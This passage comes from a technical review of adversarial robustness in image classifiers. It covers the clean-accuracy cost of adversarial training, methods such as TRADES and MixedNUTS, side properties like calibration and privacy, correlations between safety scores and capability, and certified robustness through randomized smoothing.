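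| List | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to best by that year | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

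The gap to the best model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model when they could have deployed any classifier. It overstates how much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices, because the best undefended models have other advantages. On ImageNet, the best score, 91.0%, is from CoCa, a 2022 model pretrained on billions of outside images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Bunzel tried to account for this by also computing the reference scores without models marked as using extra data, but the best score stayed the same on every list, so the marking is apparently unreliable.

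Using the median undefended model as the baseline almost halves the gap on ImageNet, where the 105 undefended entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy. It makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the median entry scores 98.9%. Comparing models from the same year barely changes the gap, because undefended models had reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

### Problems with the matched comparison

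Matching the architecture should come closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. But Bunzel found published scores for the exact architecture of only 90 of the 186 models. Another 94 are matched to a related network whose score is known, and two have no match.

Some stand-ins are too weak. The stand-in for the WideResNet-70-16, which many leading robust models use, is a WideResNet-40-8 that scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. An undefended 70-16 would probably score higher, since even the far smaller WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0%. Weak stand-ins also explain why some l2 models seem to lose nothing. The leading l2 model scores 95.51%, slightly above its stand-in but below the 28-10.

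Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain an outright mistake. It puts the leading robust model, which scores 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in, so the stand-in would have scored 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75%, less than six points above the leading robust model. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high.

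With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points on the main CIFAR-10 list, 4.0 on the CIFAR-10 l2 list, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These are the best estimates in the audit, although the CIFAR-100 figure rests on ten models and the l2 figure on nine. Restricting the comparison to exact matches narrows the gap only on CIFAR-100, although the audit's abstract says that it narrows the gap without naming an exception. The gap widens on both CIFAR-10 lists and doesn't change on ImageNet, where every match was already exact.

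The other references are limited too, because Papers with Code's lists had been trimmed before Bunzel used them, and those for CIFAR contain only 20 to 22 undefended models, so a single entry can shift the median. Some of the audit's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. This section uses the numbers in the tables because they match the scores on RobustBench.

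### The most robust models lose less

The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 list average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points below the best undefended model. That gap is about half the average for the whole list. The top ten on each of the other three lists also have a smaller gap than their list's average, at 5.7 points under l2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

This does not rule out a trade-off for any one network and dataset, because these models differ in much more than their robustness. The leaders tend to be larger and to have trained on more images. Croce and colleagues mark models that used extra data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

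Robust models have also become more accurate. On ImageNet, robust models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. Undefended models improved faster at first, so the gap on CIFAR-10 between the average robust model and the best model at the time was 6.4 points in 2018 and 8.1 in 2024.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

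*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple classification task in which no model can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number whose average is shifted very slightly towards the correct label.

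Suppose there are 900 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label. Any one of them has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who is allowed to change every feature by 0.2 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.1 in the right direction to 0.1 in the wrong direction. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a model that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

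A model cannot escape the problem by combining the two. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it may err on at most 1% of inputs. Even if all these errors fall among the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong, the model must side with the weak features on four fifths of them. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look just like these, with a strong feature that points one way and weak features that point the other. The model again sides with the weak features four times out of five, but now they are wrong. Its robust accuracy is thus at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if δ is the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong,

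$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A model with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because the task itself puts clean and robust accuracy in conflict.

The theorem doesn't show that photographs have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits behave similarly, gaining accuracy but losing robustness as they use more weak features. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, when there are few training images, and reduces it only when there are more. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

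### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after an allowed change, because they lie too close to the boundary between two classes. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

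$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),y) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the model if its output changes under attack, whether or not the original output was correct. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to the second term.

A WideResNet-34-10 was trained twice on CIFAR-10, with different settings. The errors under attack come from 1,000 steps of PGD, which can miss adversarial examples, so the boundary errors are lower bounds.

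| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 11.4% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 15.1% | 28.5% | 43.6% |

The second setting had a natural error 3.7 points higher than the first and a boundary error 11.2 points lower. With ordinary training, the same network had a natural error of 4.7%, so the more robust setting lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. This comparison is better controlled than most of those in VanillaBench because one team trained all three models.

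In experiments with a smaller network, each point of robust accuracy gained came with a larger loss of clean accuracy as 1/λ increased. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the trade-off to the objective used in adversarial training. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat, but only 70% would after a small change. An accurate model should become less confident too. Standard adversarial training penalises this drop in confidence because it compares the model's output on the altered picture with the right answer for the original.

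Pang and colleagues propose comparing the model's prediction for an altered picture with the right answer for that picture instead of the right answer for the original. A perfectly accurate model then has no robust error, so in principle accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. But nobody knows the exact probability of each label for every altered picture, so they derived a practical substitute that measures the difference between probabilities by squared error instead of the usual logarithmic measure.

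With a million generated training images, this change raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.97% to 88.61%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 61.04%. On CIFAR-100, a larger network gained 5.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robustness. The CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is still more than seven points below that of an undefended network of the same design. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when training data is limited.

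Recent gains without extra data are small. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a model classifies correctly but gets wrong under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy. Their full method, which also adds a new training term, brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for ordinary adversarial training.

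Another approach is to combine the outputs of an undefended model and a robust one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relies on the tendency of robust models to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. It gives the undefended model's preferred class a fixed weight, and chooses a different class only if the robust model is confident enough in it.

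For example, suppose the undefended model has 40% of the vote and gives "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust model has the other 60%. If the robust model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, "cat" wins by 0.48 to 0.46. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.4, "dog" wins by 0.64 to 0.30. In general, when the robust model has weight α, its top class wins whenever it gives that class a probability more than (1 − α)/α above the one it gives the undefended model's choice. An attacker with complete control over the undefended model therefore cannot make the combined answer wrong if the robust model is right by more than this margin.

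MixedNUTS first adjusts the robust model's scores to widen the gap between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The adjustment has three tunable parameters, and neither network needs retraining. The results list clean accuracy first, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Undefended part | Robust part | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
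| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.9 points of accuracy on clean images and loses only 0.9 under attack. The fixed vote has no useful gradient, so Bai and colleagues used a smooth substitute when they ran AutoAttack. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, then found no further errors. That is a good sign, though Bai and colleagues were testing their own defence.

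Mixed classifiers seem to account for the smallest gaps in VanillaBench. On all three l-infinity lists, the model closest to the best undefended one has a clean accuracy that matches either MixedNUTS or an earlier mixture from the same line of work. The mixtures still trail the undefended networks they contain by 3 to 8 points, and running two networks adds about 25% to the computation per image on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet.

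### How many attacks make robustness worthwhile

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. For example, the CIFAR-10 record model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while an undefended model has 95.34% clean accuracy but fails on every attacked image. If attackers have altered 100 out of 10,000 images, the robust model classifies about 9,342 correctly and the undefended one about 9,439. If they have altered 500, the robust model does better, with about 9,268 correct compared with 9,057.

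The two models are equally good when the robust model's extra mistakes on clean images cancel out the attacks it withstands. Let g be the gap in clean accuracy, r the robust accuracy, and k the cost of an error on an attacked image relative to an ordinary error. The break-even share of attacked images is

$$a = \frac{g}{g + k\,r}$$

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, k is 1 and the break-even share is 0.0174 / (0.0174 + 0.7528), or about 2.3%. The table shows the same calculation for the best undefended models and for the leading robust models on the other l-infinity lists.

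| Robust model (clean / robust) | Undefended model | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, attacks ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (93.6% / 75.28%) | 95.34% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (93.6% / 75.28%) | 99.5% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet (78.80% / 62.12%) | 91.0% | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (75.13% / 44.78%) | 96.08% | 31.9% | 4.5% |

The choice of undefended model matters much more here than small errors in the robustness score. If the record model's robust accuracy is 73.10%, as the RobustBench software lists it, the first two figures that weight errors equally become 2.3% and 7.5%. By the same arithmetic, MixedNUTS beats its own robust component on CIFAR-10 unless attackers alter more than 58% of the images.

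The assumption that the undefended model always fails is realistic for an attacker with full knowledge of it, as the zeros in the MixedNUTS results show. An attacker who cannot see inside the model may succeed less often, which would raise the break-even share. Attackers who make larger changes than the budget allows would also raise it, because the robust model would withstand fewer attacks.

The calculation also treats attacked images as a random sample, but real attackers can choose which image to submit and try again if it fails. If four different images each have an independent 24.72% chance of getting past the robust model, at least one succeeds 68% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a system where an attacker needs only one success, such as a face recognition login.

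Finally, the share of images that are attacked can change with the model. Attackers may give up on a robust system, or many may target an undefended one once they learn it is easy to fool. An operator would also have to include the cost of training and running the robust model, and test both models on its own images, since few applications sort small photographs into ten classes.

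## Other properties of robust models, and why they are seldom reported

Adversarial training affects other properties of a model besides its accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured several of them on the models they had collected for RobustBench, mostly on CIFAR-10 models trained for the l-infinity budget of 8/255. Later studies covered more models and properties. The results are mixed, and a few reverse when researchers use a different measure.

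### Confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the test images into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

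Here n_b is the number of images in group b. A model that is 70% confident in every answer but right 90% of the time has an error of 20%.

Croce and colleagues found that the robust models had an average error of 21%, and the worst reached 70%, compared with 4% for an undefended model. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. One plausible reason is that they often misclassified the altered images they trained on, which made their confidence too low for clean images.

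Much of this miscalibration is easy to correct with temperature rescaling, which divides a model's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of the top class rises from 67% to 87%. The top class stays the same, so rescaling changes neither clean nor robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues chose the best constant for each model, most of the gap to the undefended model disappeared. Some l2 models were better calibrated than the undefended one before rescaling, but not after. It is therefore fairer to compare models after rescaling, since most of the 21% error comes from omitting it.

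*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures of quality. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, it compared robust models with undefended versions of the same networks. Calibration error again tended to rise with adversarial training, although an earlier study of one family of networks had found that it fell.

Ideally, a classifier has low confidence when a picture belongs to none of its classes, so that an operator can set the picture aside. Croce and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 models pictures of other objects, house numbers and textures. They scored each model by the chance that a random CIFAR-10 picture gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a model that cannot tell them apart. The l-infinity models generally did worse than the undefended model. Extra training data helped undefended models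 with this task but gave robust models no similar benefit. The l2 models did about as well as undefended ones. One model did better because its designers had trained it for this task as well as for robustness, so designers can avoid the loss if they train for both.

### Differences between classes

Average robust accuracy can hide poor robustness on a particular class. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found large differences in robustness between classes. Models were especially vulnerable on images of deer under l-infinity attacks, but not under l2 attacks.

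Robust accuracy was less unequal across classes in more robust models, as measured by its standard deviation divided by its average. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the measure falls as the average rises even if the classes stay equally far apart. For example, a standard deviation of 15 points is 0.30 of an average of 50%, but only 0.21 of an average of 70%. The training method also matters. MART gave noticeably more unequal results than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of about 57%.

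Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training made their classifiers treat classes less equally, which seems to contradict Croce and colleagues' result. But Hesse and colleagues compared robust models with undefended ones on clean images, whereas Croce and colleagues compared robust models with each other on attacked images. The results can both hold if adversarial training creates inequality but better versions of it create less inequality.

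### What the model reveals about its training data

The simplest privacy test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an image was in the training set. Croce and colleagues ran this test using the models' confidence on attacked training and test images. Some robust models leaked more than an undefended model and others leaked less. Leakage was not strongly linked to robust accuracy.

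The leak depended mainly on how much better a model did on its training images than on new ones. An attacker can guess "training image" whenever the model classifies an image correctly. For example, the RobustBench model with 71.07% robust accuracy correctly classified 93.4% of training images and 73.9% of test images under one attack. If half the images come from each set, this rule is right for 93.4% of the training images and 26.1% of the test images, or about 60% overall. In the experiments, using the model's confidence did little better than this rule.

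A more ambitious attacker tries to reconstruct the training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* examines this attack on face-recognition models and connects it to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but are invisible to people and can be destroyed by tiny changes. The paper proposes that a model relying on such patterns contains little that an attacker could turn into a recognisable face.

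The researchers first looked at three existing defences against reconstruction, all meant to limit how much information about the training images the model keeps. The defences made reconstruction harder but also made the models easier to fool. Across 18 models, a linear formula based on clean accuracy and on accuracy under three very small perturbation budgets explained about 93% of the variation in reconstruction success. This alone would be modest evidence, because a formula with four inputs fits 18 points fairly easily.

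The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained ten copies of one network, using a method that reverses adversarial training on five chosen at random and ordinary training on the rest. This method alters a picture of one person until the model classifies it as someone else, then trains the model to give that wrong answer, which rewards the use of non-robust features. A separate face-recognition model identified the right person in 84% of attackers' reconstructions with ordinary training and 6.5% with the reversed method.

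If non-robust features protect privacy, removing them should expose the training data. However, the experiments are only indirect evidence about the models on RobustBench, because they made networks less robust, and the existing defences left almost no accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. Nearly all the tests also used faces, where a typical member of a class is one identifiable person. Reconstructing a typical image from a CIFAR-10 class, such as frogs, would not harm anyone's privacy.

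### New pictures and new attacks

Images can also differ from a model's training data for ordinary reasons, such as weather or a different camera. Researchers call this distribution shift. Croce and colleagues tested clean accuracy on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, on pictures from another source, and on pictures with fog, blur or noise. Models with higher robust accuracy were usually more accurate on all three. Robust models, especially those trained against l2 attacks, also tended to be more accurate than undefended ones on the pictures with fog, blur or noise.

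Hesse and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training improved robustness to sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects, but they measured robustness as a fraction of clean accuracy. If an undefended model classifies 80% of clean images and 40% of sketches correctly, and a robust model 70% and 37%, the robust model scores higher on this measure (53% against 50%) even though it gets fewer sketches right. Their results on shape are easier to interpret. Adversarially trained models classified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat, as people do, more often than undefended models did.

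*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how robust accuracy changes when either the pictures or the attack differs from those used in training. It tested 706 robust models on 23 kinds of changed pictures and six unfamiliar attacks. Two of the attacks were norm-bounded, with a larger budget or a different distance measure. The other four included small colour shifts and slight warping of the picture.

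For CIFAR-10 models trained for l-infinity, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points both on changed pictures and under unfamiliar attacks. Models trained for l2 lost 20 and 42 points, respectively. The table ranks six l-infinity models by their results on the usual test and by their average on the two harder ones.

| Model or training method | Usual robust accuracy | Changed pictures | Unfamiliar attacks | Rank, usual → harder tests |
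|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better generated images, 70-layer network | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 → 2 |
| Mixture of a robust and an undefended network | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 → 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 → 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 → 3 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 → 99 |
| A fast, cheap form of adversarial training | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 → 112 |

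Li and colleagues warn of diminishing returns because the best models lose the most points. The first model in the table loses about 31 points on average across the two harder tests, and the last loses 18, but each keeps about 57% of its usual score. Each point gained on the leaderboard comes with roughly half a point on the harder tests.

RobustBench had already reported a similar trend for altered images. Li and colleagues note on their project's website that this earlier result covered only three kinds of change and 39 models with similar architectures, too few to support predictions. Across their 706 models, the usual score predicts robustness well for many kinds of altered images, but poorly for attacks that no norm limits, such as warping and recolouring.

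The exceptions are large. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the pictures contained random noise, compared with an average loss of 9. The hypersphere model rose 67 places because it scored unusually high against unfamiliar attacks. It may really resist them, but such a score can also mean that an attack works badly on one model. Li and colleagues ran the warping, colour and perceptual attacks with fixed settings, and many earlier defences looked stronger than they were because they were tested that way.

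Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar attacks more broadly in *MultiRobustBench*, running 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against all 180 combinations of attack type and strength in their leaderboard. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model was less accurate under its worst attack than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

A model's worst-case accuracy over 180 attacks depends on how extreme the strongest attacks are. Dai and colleagues therefore also divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy they could get by training models specifically against that attack. If a model keeps 30% accuracy and the best model trained against the attack keeps 60%, the ratio is 50%. This helps distinguish attacks that are hard for every model from those that a particular model resists poorly but could have been trained to resist better.

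*Auto-ART*, the automated testing program, produced similar but less reliable results for ten RobustBench models. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several distances than under l-infinity alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst distance. The worst distance was usually l1, the sum of the changes to pixel values. But budgets for different distances have no common scale, and a smaller l1 budget would have given a smaller drop.

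The paper also contains errors. Its abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but its results section gives 11.2. Its check for gradient masking flags models with large gradients, but thermometer encoding and overconfident models stop PGD because their gradients are zero. The general finding agrees with the two larger studies, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

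### Robust models and human judgement

Unlimited attacks on robust models often produce pictures that people recognise, which has led some researchers to hope that these models classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make robust models disagree. They chose two of four leading ImageNet models and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until each model classified the image as its assigned class with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 images.

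The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on images where all ten viewers agreed, the models did no better than chance.

The design partly determines this result. On every image the two models prefer opposite labels, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The four models must therefore average 50% agreement, which makes the average uninformative. Reznik and colleagues point out that one model could still have agreed with people far more than the others. None did, which is informative.

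Their test of 17 other robust models from RobustBench avoids this problem, because these models were not used to make the images. On average, the models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more with people, though with only 17 models the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

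All 21 models in the study were robust, so it does not show that robust models are less like people than undefended ones. In earlier work on small images, one member of the team found that people usually sided with the robust model when it disagreed with an undefended one. The new result concerns images far from any training photograph, whereas adversarial training directly controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs.

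### Which robustness scores rise with general ability

Reporting only one of these properties would matter less if they all improved together as models got better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely various safety scores follow general capability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

For language models, they combined the results of 12 standard tests into one capability score. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with the ranking by each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table below, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something it is supposed to refuse.

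| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs selected for being hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI: language questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with altered words and sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: a version with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
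| PGD on ImageNet, budget 8/255 | −41.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |

A developer could therefore raise a score on ImageNet-A or ANLI by building a more capable model, but could not expect to raise accuracy under PGD that way. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed test sets are more open to safetywashing than attacks computed for each model. That cannot fully explain the difference, because their jailbreak prompts were also fixed in advance, and scores on those did not rise with capability. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

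The figure for PGD comes from 63 adversarially trained classifiers. Those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under attack, whereas the leaders on RobustBench have high accuracy on both measures. The negative correlation could arise if the collection mixed models trained for different perturbation budgets, because training for a smaller budget usually reduces clean accuracy less but leaves a model more vulnerable to an attack at 8/255, which is twice the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

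These results support measuring robust accuracy separately, since a high score does not simply reflect a model's general capability. Readers also need both numbers, because they cannot infer a model's accuracy from its robustness, or the reverse.

### Why papers report the score alone

Bunzel offers several explanations for why papers omit the undefended baseline, though he did not count how many do. Among the exceptions, Mądry and colleagues gave the accuracy of the same network with ordinary training, and the MixedNUTS paper gives results for both of its component networks. But the RobustBench leaderboard lacks this baseline and has no columns for calibration, differences between classes or privacy.

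Bunzel's first explanation is that researchers write for others who work on robustness, so they compare each new model with the previous best robust one. Hesse and colleagues similarly observe that research on robustness, calibration and fairness has mostly developed separately. Both claims are informed impressions from people in the field, and neither study tested them.

His second explanation is that robust models often use different architectures and data from the models on ordinary leaderboards. This obstacle is real, and in his own audit he often had to use stand-ins for missing scores for undefended models. On the main CIFAR-10 list, 26.5% of the robust models used additional training data, as did 23.7% on the CIFAR-100 list, and it is unclear whether a fair baseline should use it too.

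But this is a better explanation of why outsiders struggle to make the comparison than of why the original researchers leave it out. A team that can train a robust network can usually train an undefended copy on the same data. If the team uses adversarial training with a seven-step attack, training the undefended copy for the same number of epochs would add only about an eighth to the compute.

Leaderboards plausibly also discourage researchers from measuring other properties. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so a method that halves calibration error but leaves robust accuracy unchanged does not move a model up the ranking. None of these studies checked for this effect by surveying researchers or comparing papers from before and after the leaderboard began.

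There is more direct evidence that the computation required is an obstacle. Li and colleagues had to attack each model on 80 sets of pictures, which made AutoAttack impractical, so they used a substitute about 32 times faster. The 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench took 2,880 evaluations for just 16 models. *Auto-ART* also cites the computation required as the reason nobody tests every combination of attacks.

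However, the work required cannot explain the other omissions. Calibration error on clean images can be calculated from the same model outputs as clean accuracy. Anyone who has run AutoAttack can calculate robust accuracy for each class by grouping the results by class. Testing a model on foggy or unfamiliar images requires no attack.

Some of these gaps may exist because researchers have not agreed on how to measure the properties. Hesse and colleagues left out the detection of unfamiliar images because the result depends on the detection method, and they note that fairness has no standard measure. Researchers who report such properties have to choose a measure and defend it, and the conflicting results on class differences show that this choice can determine whether robust models look better or worse.

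There is therefore good evidence that tests against other attacks are lacking partly because they take a lot of compute. Habit and incentives seem the most likely reasons that measurements needing little compute are seldom reported, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

### The case for a single score

Scientists normally study one property at a time. If two training methods use the same network and the same data, they share the same undefended baseline, so subtracting it does not change which method does better. Omitting the baseline is therefore not a problem for a researcher who wants to know which method resists attacks best, but it matters to someone deciding whether to use a robust model at all.

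RobustBench also reports clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, and it has notes for models designed to be compact or to need little compute for training. Its creators made many of the measurements of other properties themselves, and they warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in a real deployment.

This defence is weaker for properties that vary between training methods, because those do not cancel out in a comparison. HAT has a robust accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 60.1% for AWP, another method that used the same network design. On changed pictures AWP is ahead, with 38.2% to HAT's 35.1%. Someone choosing by the main column alone would pick HAT, even though its robustness collapses on noisy pictures.

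## Randomized smoothing and guaranteed robustness

Every robust accuracy compared so far is an upper bound, because it was measured with an attack. Certified defences come with a proof that gives a lower bound. The best-known certified defence is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and co-workers used it to build the first provably robust ImageNet classifier, but their proof guaranteed less robustness than the method provides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

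### From a vote to a radius

The method starts with any classifier f and adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. A small change to the image therefore changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can shift only slightly too.

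Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an l2 length below R can alter the answer of g, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. In practice, researchers set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the lower bound on the top class's probability is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

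The proof looks for the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies, which one would answer "cat" least often after the attacker shifts the image by δ? It turns out to be one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Its share of "cat" answers falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, the worst-case classifier still gives the original class 91% of the vote after a shift of 0.5, 63% after a shift of 1, and 50% at 1.16, where the winning class can change. Any other classifier with the same vote on the original input gives that class at least as large a share after the shift, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the original vote alone, because the worst-case classifier is consistent with that vote.

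If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of only 1.16/√3072, or about 5/255, per value. Guaranteeing robustness up to the 8/255 limit of RobustBench's main list would require a radius of 1.74. On an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers an even change of less than 1/255 per value.

### Estimating the vote

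No one can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the true probability, using a method that overstates it at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above 50%, return the class and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

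If 99,100 of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", the bound is about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote gives a bound of only 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with 2019 hardware. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

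Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. In the example above, a shift of 1.1 is inside the certified radius, but it could cut the share of "cat" answers to 55%, which is too close to a tie to distinguish reliably with 100 copies. Apart from the small sampling risk, the guarantee therefore rules out a wrong answer, but an attacker may still be able to force a refusal.

### Certified accuracy

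Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r:

$$\text{certified accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,g(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ R_i \ge r\,\big]$$

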